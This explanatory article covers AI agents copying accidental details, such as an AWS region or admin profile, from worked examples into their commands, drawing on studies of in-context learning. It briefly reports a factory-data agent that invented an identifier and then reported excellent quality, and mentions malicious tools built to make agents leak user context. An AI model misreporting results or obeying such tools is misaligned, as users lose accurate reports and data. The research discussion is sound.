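# When AI Agents Copy Accidental Details from Their Examples

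## What does it mean for an example to set a hidden parameter?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by issuing commands or calling software tools, usually over several steps. Before it starts, developers often give it a few worked examples to show what a well-formed command looks like. These examples nearly always include details that the developers didn't mean to teach. If every example happens to name the same data centre, the agent may name it too, even for a user who never mentioned it and whose files belong on another continent. The examples have then set a hidden parameter, which is a setting that nobody chose and no instruction mentions.

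### Agents, tool calls and demonstrations

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, briefly defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, other software carries out the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. The model then produces either another request or a final answer.

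One such request is a tool call, which contains the name of a tool or command and its arguments, the values passed to it. Some arguments are mandatory and others are optional. The sample weather tool in Anthropic's *Define tools* requires a location and optionally accepts a temperature unit. On a command line, optional arguments usually appear as flags, such as `--region`.

A demonstration is a worked example in the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output. Demonstrations work through in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the examples in its context without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the technique widely known with GPT-3. The model was typically given 10 to 100 pairs of an input and its correct output, then one more input,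 and had only to continue the text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a prompt as "a pattern that maps some inputs to the corresponding outputs". Nothing in the procedure marks which parts of the pattern matter. For example, a developer who pastes in three commands to teach the order of the flags also shows the model three regions, three login profiles and three file paths.

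### A constructed example

The following case is a construction, not a report of a real incident, and later sections come back to it. A developer at a company called Acme builds an agent that manages files on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider. The prompt contains three demonstrations, for requests to upload a report, publish a website and back up a database:

```
aws s3 cp /srv/acme/reports/june.csv s3://acme-prod-reports/ --region ap-southeast-2 --profile deploy-admin
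aws s3 sync /srv/acme/site/ s3://acme-prod-site/ --region ap-southeast-2 --profile deploy-admin
aws s3 cp /srv/acme/backup/orders.dump s3://acme-prod-backup/ --region ap-southeast-2 --profile deploy-admin
```

All three commands use the region ap-southeast-2, which is Sydney, and the profile deploy-admin. A profile is a named set of login details and settings, and each AWS profile can have its own region. All three commands also read from paths under /srv/acme/ and write to buckets (AWS's word for storage containers) whose names begin with acme-prod-. Suppose the developer copied the commands from a terminal after an afternoon of work on the Sydney systems, and neither AWS nor Acme requires any of these four details. They are then coincidental regularities, which are details that all the demonstrations share by accident and the task does not require.

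Now a colleague asks the agent for a storage bucket for the invoices of Birch, a customer in Germany. The request names no region. The machine on which the agent runs has a configuration file that sets eu-central-1, which is Frankfurt. The command the colleague needs is short:

```
aws s3 mb s3://birch-invoices
```

According to AWS's *mb*, the reference page for this "make bucket" command, a call without a `--region` flag creates the bucket in the configured region. The bucket lands in Frankfurt, under the colleague's usual login. The command with carry-over looks like this:

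```
aws s3 mb s3://acme-prod-birch-invoices --region ap-southeast-2 --profile deploy-admin
```

Carry-over occurs when a coincidental regularity in the examples appears in an agent's own action. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* addresses the same thing when it advises developers to vary their examples enough that Claude does not "pick up unintended patterns". Three of the four details have carried over here. The fourth, the file path, has no place in this command, but it would appear a step later if the agent looked for the invoices under /srv/acme/.

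The error is easy to miss because the command is valid. AWS ranks command-line options above environment variables and the configuration file, so the copied region overrides the correct one. The success message contains only the bucket's address, which does not include the region. AWS does not let anyone change a bucket's name or region after creation. It cites latency, cost and regulation as reasons to choose a region carefully, and all three could matter for a German customer's invoices.

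The effect of copying the profile is less predictable. If the machine has no profile called deploy-admin, the command fails and someone notices. If it does, the bucket may end up in a different account, and the agent has probably acted with an administrator's rights. A profile can also set a region, so an agent that copied `--profile deploy-admin` but left out `--region` might still put the bucket in Sydney.

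### Values, habits and strategies

The region in the example is a copied value, which is the easiest form of carry-over to spot because the same string appears in both the demonstrations and the new command.

An agent can also pick up the habit of filling an optional argument. It might write `--region eu-central-1`, the right region, only because every demonstration had a `--region` flag. The bucket is created in the right place this time, but if the command goes into a script, the script will keep creating buckets in Frankfurt after the company has changed its configuration. Anthropic treats this sensitivity as a feature. The patterns in a tool's examples indicate when to include optional parameters, so one of the three sample inputs for its weather tool leaves out the unit. A developer whose samples all include the unit suggests, perhaps without noticing, that the agent should always include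 it. Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025), in *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, found a similar effect when language models wrote documentation from example calls. With more examples, the models more often described two optional time arguments as mandatory. The researchers suspect that the repetition caused this.

An agent can copy a strategy, meaning a way of going about the task, even when no single argument shows it. All three Acme demonstrations go straight to the task without first running `aws configure list`, which prints the current region and where that setting came from. An agent that copies this approach will skip the check for the invoices too, even if it copies none of the values. In two of their three test environments, Patel and colleagues noticed that agents whose documentation ended with a list of example calls to a function kept calling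 that function.

### Convention or coincidence?

Some shared details do belong in the next command. A convention is a detail that the demonstrations share because the task or the tool requires it. In one environment that Patel and colleagues used, a simulated shop, order numbers must begin with "#", and a call without it returns an error. The examples are meant to teach the agent to include the "#".

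Examples can look the same whether a detail they share is a convention or a coincidence. Suppose now that Acme's security team blocks every bucket whose name does not begin with `acme-prod-`. Then `acme-prod-birch-invoices` is the correct name and `birch-invoices` fails, but the three demonstrations are unchanged. AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) describes policies like this, which let a security team restrict users to bucket names that include a suffix unique to the account and region.

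Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, give this situation an exact form. Demonstrations are underspecified if two different rules fit them equally well. Write *h*₁(*x*) and *h*₂(*x*) for two yes-or-no features of an input *x*, each with the value 0 or 1. In every demonstration the correct label *y* satisfies

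*y* = *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*).

In the paper's main example, every text labelled 1 is a favourable film review and every text labelled 0 is an unfavourable restaurant review, so the label could stand for either sentiment or subject. Only an input on which the two rules disagree, such as a favourable restaurant review, shows which one the model has followed.

The Acme prompt has the same structure if the developer's machine was configured for Sydney. The rules "write ap-southeast-2" and "write the region in the machine's configuration" would then both produce the three demonstrations exactly, and would give different results only for the Birch invoices. A dozen more commands from the same terminal would not distinguish between the rules, because both would fit those commands too.

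To tell the two rules apart, an agent needs information from outside the demonstrations, such as a line of documentation, a company policy, or an informative error message. Without it, an agent can also make the opposite mistake and leave out a detail that the tool requires. In the simulated shop, the error for a missing "#" was "Order not found", which gave no clue to the cause. A language model that graded the agents' attempts marked some correct calls as wrong because they included the "#", and in two trials the resulting guidelines advised removing it. When Patel and colleagues wrote the requirement into the guidelines in capital letters, the average success rate rose from 10% to 49%. An agent that never copied shared details would avoid carry-over, but it couldn't use tools like this one.

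### Defaults, inventions and attacks

An unrequested region in a command does not prove carry-over, since the value can have other origins, such as the model default. This is the value a model would choose without any demonstrations because of its training. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a user who asks about the weather without naming a place. Some Claude models may then fill in New York and Fahrenheit. They have no worked example to copy from, and the description of the location argument uses San Francisco, not New York, as its sample place.

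The Acme demonstrations avoid us-east-1, the AWS region in Northern Virginia, because a model might choose it by default. According to *create bucket*, AWS's reference page for a lower-level command, a bucket goes there if the request specifies no region. AWS's login command also offers it as the default. In *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026), the prompt for writing infrastructure files sets the region to us-east-1 "unless intent says otherwise". A value this common very likely appears often in the text on which models train. Brown and colleagues allowed for this in 2020, writing that a prompt without examples avoids spurious correlations unless they occur very broadly in the training corpus. If both the demonstrations and the agent's command used us-east-1, nobody could tell from the command whether the region came from the demonstrations or from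 training. With ap-southeast-2, the demonstrations are the likelier source, though only a run with different demonstrations could settle it.

A model can also make a value up. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports on a factory-data agent that produced a plausible but non-existent identifier when a user asked about problems at a bonding station. The query found no rows, and the agent reported excellent quality. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, measured how often models add unrequested values when they have no demonstrations. They tested nine language models small enough to run on a local machine, giving them one request at a time and a catalogue of 157 imaging and biomedical tools. Depending on the model and its settings, between 5.5% and 19.7% of the calls contained at least one value that had no basis in the request or the tool's definition. Most were settings, file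 paths and options that the user had never stated. The count does not separate defaults from inventions, and larger models may do better. Still, these values appeared without any demonstrations, so an unrequested path or flag does not necessarily come from an agent's examples.

Unlike an invented value, a carried-over value appears in the context, so a check for made-up values can miss it. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with business software, counts a parameter value as a hallucination when it is "not grounded in the trace or user input", where the trace is the record of the agent's steps. If the agent copies a region from an earlier command in the same session, that region is in the trace and does not count as a hallucination under this definition.

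Finally, attackers can shape an agent's arguments on purpose. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes malicious tools designed to get agents to select them and pass them the user's context as input. Carry-over is unintentional, since the Acme developer was not trying to get anything from the Birch invoices.

### Where demonstrations enter the context

The examples an agent copies from can be in the developer's prompt, as they all were in the Acme case, or in tool descriptions. Anthropic lets developers attach sample inputs to a tool and places them in the prompt next to the tool's definition. One-line explanations of arguments also often include a sample value, such as "e.g. San Francisco, CA". *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) describes a tool as "also a piece of context". The person who wrote a tool description may work for a different company from the agent's developer, who may never have read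 the samples in it.

Anthropic explains that on each pass through the agent loop, the application resends the original messages to the model, along with the latest tool call and its result. Earlier turns in a session can therefore become examples too. Once the agent has created one bucket in Sydney, that command is in its context as another example. Stored memory can carry examples into later sessions. Anthropic describes agents that write notes to a file and read them back later, and a command in such a note can serve as an example for an unrelated task.

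## Why would a model treat a coincidence as a rule?

Nothing in the three Acme commands shows that the Sydney region is an accident. An agent writing a fourth command can only go by what the three have in common, and researchers have two main explanations for why it copies the region. The statistical explanation is that a repeated detail is probably there for a reason, so a good learner should follow it. The other is that part of the model's internal machinery finds earlier text and repeats it.

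### The suspicious coincidence

The statistical explanation comes from research on how people learn words. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a learner who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. If the next three feps are also Dalmatians, all three meanings still fit, but the narrowest now seems much more likely. If "fep" meant any dog, four feps picked at random would be unlikely to all be Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum call such a match a "suspicious coincidence".

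Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after some examples is proportional to its prior (how plausible it was beforehand) times its likelihood (how probable it makes the examples). If a hypothesis covers *K* equally likely things and the examples are a random sample of them, the likelihood of *n* examples is (1/*K*)ⁿ. Each example that fits both a narrow and a broad hypothesis therefore raises the probability of the narrow one relative to the broad one.

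Two hypotheses could explain the region in the Acme commands. Under the fixed rule, the region is always ap-southeast-2 (Sydney). Under the open rule, it is equally likely to be any of 30 regions. Suppose the fixed rule starts out very implausible, at odds of 1 to 1,000. Each Sydney command has a probability of 1 under the fixed rule and 1/30 under the open rule, so each matching demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the fixed rule by 30.

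| Matching demonstrations | Odds, fixed rule to open rule | Probability of the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 30 to 1,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 900 to 1,000 | 47% |
| 3 | 27,000 to 1,000 | 96% |

Three demonstrations with the same region are enough to make the fixed rule nearly certain, even if its starting odds are 1 to 1,000. If they are 1 to 10,000, the rule reaches a probability of 73% after three demonstrations and 99% after four. A single demonstration with another region rules it out, because that demonstration would be impossible under the fixed rule.

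The prior matters more than it appears to from the table. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who found every logically possible hypothesis equally plausible would never generalise, because the best hypothesis would always be the one that contains only the examples. For Acme, that would be "write one of these three commands". To generalise, a learner must start with some idea of which details tend to stay fixed and which tend to vary. A language model can only get such ideas from its training.

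### What training has to do with it

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes one way training could produce this kind of inference. Most documents stick to one pattern. An encyclopedia biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the document's pattern, which the paper calls its latent concept. The model uses the same ability when it reads a prompt full of examples. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the most likely continuation is "Polish", because the lines share the concept of a name followed by a nationality.

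In symbols, the prediction averages over all concepts *θ*, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

*p*(output | prompt) = ∫ *p*(output | *θ*, prompt) *p*(*θ* | prompt) d*θ*

As examples accumulate, the model gives more and more weight to the concept they share. Xie and colleagues proved that its predictions then become as good as they can be, but only in a simplified setting where training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random text generators) and the language model has learned their distribution exactly. The shared concept must also be distinguishable, which roughly means that the text it generates differs from the text of every rival concept by more than the error caused by prompts looking unlike ordinary documents.

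If this account is even roughly right for real models, the Acme prompt resembles part of someone's terminal history, where a region that appears three times in a row usually appears the fourth time too, so copying it is a good prediction. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) showed on a small scale how training can instil such a habit. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to tell landbirds from waterbirds using labelled examples in its context. In 90% of the training cases, the background of the photograph, land or water, matched the bird. Because this match held for both the examples and the new photograph, training did not discourage the model from using the background, and it did worse on test photographs that broke the pattern. They then changed the training so that the background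 still matched the bird in the examples but did not help identify the bird in the new photograph. On data with a strong background signal, the resulting model was much more robust.

Ordinary text is probably closer to the first kind of training, because the next line of a log or a script usually shares the incidental details of the lines before it.

### The author's habit and the user's wish

The calculation in the table is flawed because it considers only two hypotheses. A third is that whoever wrote the demonstrations works in Sydney. This hypothesis also gives every demonstration a probability of 1, so the demonstrations can't shift the odds between it and the fixed rule.

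Suppose the habit starts out 100 times as plausible as the fixed rule, which seems a modest assumption, and the open rule 1,000 times as plausible. After three demonstrations, the open rule is almost ruled out, while the habit has a probability of about 99% and the fixed rule about 1%. More commands of the same kind would hardly change those two probabilities. The demonstrations show where Acme's developer works, which has no bearing on where a colleague wants to keep a German customer's invoices.

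The two concepts generate identical text, so they are not distinguishable in Xie and colleagues' sense, and the proof does not guarantee that the model will settle on the right one. Si and colleagues' underspecified demonstrations create the same situation.

A model that continues text could also copy the region even if it correctly represents it as the author's habit, because it might continue the author's session instead of writing a command for the colleague. If the same developer had typed the fourth command, it would name Sydney under either hypothesis. The hypotheses predict different commands only when the command is for someone else. Further training to follow instructions presumably makes this mistake less likely, but experiments would have to show by how much.

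Narrow hypotheses deserve their advantage only if the examples are a random sample of the thing to be learned, and people seem to know this. In one condition of an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, the experimenter pointed to three similar objects and called each a fep. Adults and preschool children then applied the word only to objects of that narrow type. In another condition, the experimenter named one fep and asked the learner to pick out two more, with a sticker as a prize for the children. Learners naturally picked similar objects, and the experimenter confirmed that they were feps. The evidence was essentially the same, but this time both adults and children applied the word more broadly, since their own choices had made the examples similar. By the same logic, if the developer's reasons for using Sydney had nothing to do with what the agent should do, each demonstration multiplies the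 odds by 1 instead of 30, and the probability of the fixed rule stays at 0.1%.

Even when the choice of region reflects a rule, three commands may not be three pieces of evidence. In Xu and Tenenbaum's study, four-year-olds narrowed a word's meaning after seeing three different Dalmatians labelled once each, but not after seeing one Dalmatian labelled three times, which provides only one independent sample. The Acme developer set the region once, and it then appeared in every command of the afternoon. That one decision justifies multiplying by 30 once, which brings the fixed rule to 3%, and a learner reaches 96% only by counting the decision three times.

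### How often details agree by accident

A command has many details, some with few possible values, so several independent demonstrations can agree on one of them by chance. Agreement on the region would be more surprising. If 30 regions were equally likely, three demonstrations would all use the same one only once in 900 cases.

Suppose each demonstration contains ten fields that are irrelevant to the task, and each field takes one of four equally likely values. The chance that a given field has the same value in all of *n* independent demonstrations is (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that this happens to at least one of the ten is

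1 − (1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)¹⁰.

A careful author who makes up three unrelated demonstrations will leave at least one coincidental regularity in them 48% of the time.

Few authors work that way, because it is quicker to copy the first example and edit what has to change. As a rough model, suppose each field in a later example keeps its value from the first with probability one half, and otherwise takes a new random value.

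| Demonstrations | At least one constant field, all values fresh | At least one constant field, half the values copied |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | over 99% |
| 3 | 48% | over 99% |
| 4 | 15% | 94% |
| 5 | 4% | 81% |

Going from three examples to five nearly removes the problem when the examples are independent but hardly helps when they are copied, so the number of examples is a poor measure of how much accidental agreement they contain.

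Whether such agreement is harmful depends on the learner's priors. When three demonstrations agree on a field with four possible values, they multiply the odds of a fixed rule by 64. If those odds started at 1 to 1,000, the rule's probability is still only about 6%. A learner with sensible priors would therefore disregard the agreement, but one with weak priors, or none, would take it as evidence of a rule.

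### Do language models weigh evidence like this?

Results so far are mixed, and most come from toy problems with small or older models. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed small open models a series of coin flips and measured the probability they gave to heads. Before any flips, all the models leaned towards heads. Telling models without instruction training how often the coin landed on heads hardly changed their predictions, which stayed at about 60% to 80% heads. Showing them actual flips had much more effect, and as few as three made a clear difference. The models behaved most like a Bayesian learner that slowly forgets, giving recent flips slightly more weight than old ones. Their errors came mainly from bad priors and less from bad updating.

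Models with instruction training followed the stated odds better, and agents run on such models. An agent might therefore follow an instruction such as "use the configured region" even after seeing three Sydney commands.

Researchers also dispute whether such behaviour counts as Bayesian. *AutoElicit*, a 2024 paper on getting expert knowledge out of language models, describes work from the same year which found that models violate the martingale property. A learner has this property if its forecast does not drift, on average, as it sees data drawn from its own predictions. Bayesian learners have it whenever the order of the data doesn't matter.

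*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reports a direct test of the suspicious coincidence, using a task called the number game. The player is told that a computer program has produced, say, 93, 43, 83 and 53, and must judge whether it would also produce some other number. People strongly favour "ends in 3" over "odd", and their preference for the narrowest rule grows with the number of examples. None of the five models tested showed a strong effect of this kind when simply asked. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the questions, while people answered yes to 24%. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, GPT-4o behaved almost exactly like people, and the other models improved less consistently. Worked examples of step-by-step reasoning also helped GPT-4o.

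So a model may need the relevant property in view before a coincidence can influence it. A region code is already in view because the same string appears in every command. The negative result is therefore only weak evidence that models don't copy regions and paths. It may be more informative about subtler regularities, such as the fact that none of the Acme demonstrations checks the configuration first.

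In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave the same game to o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and compared its answers and people's with those of several versions of a Bayesian learner. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and 1 means completely different ones, the standard Bayesian learner differed from people by 0.36 and from o1-mini by 0.56. A version without priors, which picks whichever rule makes the examples most probable, was much further from people (0.66) and closer to o1-mini (0.42). When o1-mini saw only one number, it mostly accepted that number and no others.

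Without a prior, a learner like this would favor the fixed rule after the first of the three demonstrations, because "always Sydney" gives that command a probability of 1 and "any region" gives it 1/30. In the ten-field example, the same learner would adopt every field that happened to be constant. Commands differ from number sets, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B gave less systematic answers than o1-mini, so this is only a possible explanation.

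*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 with people on 258 psychology experiments. Larger and more recent models came closer to human judgements, but a gap remains. On the text experiments, the squared correlation between the best model's average answers and people's was 0.59, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. The models' answers also varied little when the same question was repeated. That doesn't prove that a model considers only one rule, but the possibility would matter for an agent after two Sydney commands. An agent that gives the fixed rule a 47% probability has good reason to check the configuration, but it would have no reason to if it had already committed to that rule.

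### How a model copies

The second explanation starts with the model's parts. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on these mechanisms, explains copying with the sequence A B C A B, which a copying model continues with C. This takes two heads in different layers. If we pretend that `--region` and `ap-southeast-2` are single tokens, the steps in the Acme prompt are as follows.

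1. As the model processes the demonstrations, a head in an early layer adds information to each position about the token just before it. The position of `ap-southeast-2` now carries the information that `--region` came before.
2. The model writes `--region` in its new command.
3. A head in a later layer, the induction head, matches the new `--region` with that information and attends to the position of `ap-southeast-2`.
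4. The induction head raises the probability of `ap-southeast-2` as the next token.

The steps can then repeat, because each copied token sets up the match for the next one. In all three demonstrations, `--profile` follows the region and `deploy-admin` follows `--profile`. No step depends on whether the task requires the token, so the same circuit would also copy the "#" that an order number does need.

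Researchers first described this circuit in models with only two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) then argued more broadly that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning, in large models as well as small ones. This was the leading view for several years.

Later work has complicated the explanation based on induction heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads that carry a compact representation of a whole task, such as "give the opposite". To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If the correct answer becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task. These function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. Some, but not all, are also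 induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Disabling the function-vector heads hurt performance on tasks taught by example far more than disabling the induction heads did, especially in the larger models. In models above one billion parameters, disabling the induction heads while sparing the best function-vector heads did about as little harm as disabling heads at random. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict with the 2022 paper mainly to that paper's measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change later in training.

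Induction heads may still contribute to carry-over, because the output is already in the prompt and can be copied. In Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, the correct answer is not in the prompt, so a head that only copies could contribute little.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studies four open models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters and distinguishes attention heads that copy token by token from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. With the token-copying heads disabled, the models could no longer repeat nonsense strings but could still translate words. They also began to paraphrase where they had previously copied. Llama-3-8B, for example, turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. A profile name or a file path is an arbitrary string that is useless unless every character is right, so models probably rely on the token-copying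 heads to reproduce it. They could pick up a naming style or a habit of filling in optional flags through more abstract kinds of copying.

How much a model relies on each route also depends on how it is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a conventional model of 3 billion parameters with two others, one that had grown by duplicating its layers during training and one that runs the same layers several times. These two depended more on induction heads than the conventional model did, though function-vector heads remained important.

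Heads can also have opposing effects on the answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three small models four examples of a rule for labelling pairs of numbers and sorted the task-sensitive heads by their effect on the answer. Some supported the correct label and others suppressed it. Disabling the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. Wang also mentions earlier work on heads that make tokens from the context less likely when other parts of the model have made them too likely. Whether a model copies a region therefore depends on the balance between heads that promote it and heads that suppress it, and the same prompt may produce the copy in one model and not in another.

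### Where the two accounts meet

The statistical and circuit accounts can both be true, because the first describes which inference a learner should draw and the second describes some of the parts of the model that might produce it. Xu and Tenenbaum did not claim that the mind computes explicit probabilities, and Gupta and colleagues likewise say only that the models' predictions behave in a roughly Bayesian way.

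In both accounts, carry-over is a by-product of the ability that lets a model learn conventions, and the demonstrations alone give the model no way to distinguish the author's habits from what the user wants.

The two explanations differ on what happens when a demonstration breaks the pattern. In the calculation, one command with a Frankfurt region rules out the fixed rule. In the circuit, that command only adds another continuation of `--region` to copy, and the induction head may still favour Sydney. This is one reason to test whether varied examples work instead of assuming they do.

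No one has shown that either account explains the behavior of the large commercial models behind most agents. Researchers need access to a model's internals to disable a head, and the experiments above stop at about 8 billion parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that copying becomes more complex in models with more layers, though the core principle stays the same. Researchers have tried the number game on commercial models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, but it shows only the models' answers, and only to questions about numbers. Many agents also reason in writing before they act. That could make an accidental pattern stand out more, as it did for GPT-4o in the number game, or it could prompt the agent to ask whose region the command should use. Neither account is enough to predict how often a current agent would put the Birch invoices in Sydney.

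## Which shared details do models pick up in controlled tests?

Controlled tests can show which of two rules a model follows when its demonstrations fit both. Most of these experiments ask the model for a label rather than a command, and the most thorough ones used GPT-3 and other models from 2022 and 2023, which are now outdated. The experiments show what kinds of detail could mislead a model, but not how often such details mislead current agents.

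### Sixteen examples that fit two rules

In January 2023, Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3 with underspecified demonstrations, including the film and restaurant reviews. The base model, davinci, was trained only to continue text. The other, text-davinci-002, was also trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations in random order, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0, and both candidate rules fit all 16. The models then labelled 1,200 new texts for which the two rules gave different labels. The researchers averaged the results over three different sets of demonstrations.

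Each rule *h* gets its own accuracy score:

accuracy(*h*) = (test items on which the model's label equals *h*(*x*)) / 1,200.

The two rules disagree on every test item, so their scores always add up to 100%. The table gives the score for the rule the dataset's makers intended, such as sentiment for reviews. In the entailment rows, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Usual rule and its rival | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
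|---|---|---|
| Sentiment or final punctuation mark | 98% | 99% |
| Sentiment or subject (film, restaurant) | 56% | 92% |
| Entailment or genre of the text | 12% | 66% |
| Entailment or word overlap | 31% | 61% |
| Answer to a question or the question's first word | 40% | 80% |
| Toxicity or religion mentioned | 51% | 42% |
| Toxicity or race mentioned | 53% | 51% |
| Toxicity or words in capitals | 32% | 49% |

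Both models relied on sentiment much more than on punctuation, although an exclamation mark predicted the label just as well. They also relied on sentiment more than on review length or the presence of a word such as "food". The only close comparison was between sentiment and subject, where the base model was almost evenly split.

On tasks with pairs of texts, however, the base model mostly labelled by genre or shared words rather than by the usual rule, whether one sentence followed from the other. The instruction-tuned model preferred the usual rule in all of these comparisons. Si and colleagues suggest that its extra training may have included similar tasks. If so, it had only learned what people usually want from this kind of question and had not become better at spotting coincidences in general.

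With online comments, neither model clearly preferred the rule based on toxicity or the one based on the religion, race or gender mentioned. A score near 50% could mean that the model used each rule half the time, or that it used neither and guessed. Si and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about fairness from this one setting.

### Attempts to steer the choice

The researchers then tried four ways to steer the models towards one rule. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "positive" and "negative", put an instruction at the top, or added a one-sentence explanation to every demonstration. The fourth way was to replace half the demonstrations with ones where the two rules gave different labels, and to label these by the rule they wanted the models to follow. The table shows the average effects in percentage points. The columns for the usual rule leave out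 the sentiment tasks, where there was little room to improve.

| Change to the prompt | Towards usual rule, base | Towards usual rule, tuned | Towards rival, base | Towards rival, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful labels | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
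| Half the demonstrations decide | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

On average, instructions barely helped the base model but helped the tuned one considerably. Even the tuned model sometimes failed, though. Instructing it to label reviews by their final punctuation mark raised its score for punctuation from 1% to only about 15%. Explanations such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1" raised the score to about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. Eight demonstrations that contradicted the sentiment rule raised it to 2%.

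The last figure is hard to reconcile with the strict Bayesian calculation, in which a single contradiction rules a hypothesis out. To keep favouring the sentiment hypothesis after eight contradictions, a learner would have to expect many examples to be mislabelled. Si and colleagues suggest instead that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a task the model already knows. A list of labelled reviews looks like sentiment analysis, and once the model has recognised that task, the labels in the demonstrations have little effect on its answers.

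But a strong preference doesn't fully explain why some instructions fail. The tuned model also preferred sentiment to subject, by 92% to 8%, yet the same kind of instruction reversed that to 1% against 99%. A review's subject is part of its meaning, unlike its punctuation, length or word overlap. Si and colleagues found features like these three hard to steer towards under all conditions, and suspect that models have trouble recognising some of them, such as overlap. So an instruction seems to work only when it can overcome the model's preference and the model can readily detect the feature. The study doesn't establish where the preferences come from in training.

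These results suggest that an agent whose model strongly expects a certain kind of task may ignore accidental details in its examples, but may also ignore examples that a developer added to correct it.

### Hindsight Neglect

A more capable model can do worse than a weaker one because it can notice a misleading pattern that the weaker one misses. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) used a public contest to collect tasks on which larger language models perform worse than smaller ones. In one of the 11 winning entries, Hindsight Neglect, the answers in the demonstrations were correct but also happened to fit a misleading pattern.

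Each demonstration describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether the person made the right decision. The right answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is the average of its possible results, weighted by probability. The task's anonymous author chose ten demonstrations in which people who took good bets won and people who took bad ones lost, so judging each decision by its outcome also gave the right answer.

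The final question separates them. In one case, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The expected value is

0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70,

so taking the bet was a mistake, even though it paid off. Human checkers agreed with the intended answers in every case they examined.

Small models answered about as well as chance. Above roughly 10²² training operations, many models fell below chance, which means they consistently followed the outcome. McKenzie and colleagues explain that the small models could neither work out the expected value nor pick up the coincidence, whereas larger ones could pick up the coincidence.

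Even larger models recovered. Google's PaLM first got worse with size and then better, and GPT-4 did well. McKenzie and colleagues think that a model eventually becomes capable enough to infer the real task and rely less on the particular examples. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) later tested whether models do worse when they reason for longer, and found little such decline on tasks from the contest. That result concerns the length of the reasoning and doesn't show that reasoning makes a model immune to coincidences in its examples.

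We can't safely assume that a large enough model will also stop copying regions. The bets contain everything needed to answer correctly, so a model that can do the arithmetic doesn't need the examples. But the Acme agent can't use arithmetic to work out where Birch's invoices belong.

### Correlations that did no harm

Some coincidences have no effect, and some even help. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used pairs of sentences that share a grammatical feature, such as a clause after a verb like "knew" or "believed". "The professors knew that the students ran" implies that the students ran, but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not imply that the tourists shouted.

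For each of six features, the researchers built prompts of 16 demonstrations. Eight had the feature and all carried the same label. The other eight carried the opposite label and came from a different dataset. The researchers then tested the models on 2,000 new pairs that all had the feature, with the correct answers split evenly between the two labels. A model that had learned to predict the label from the feature would give every pair the same label and score 50%.

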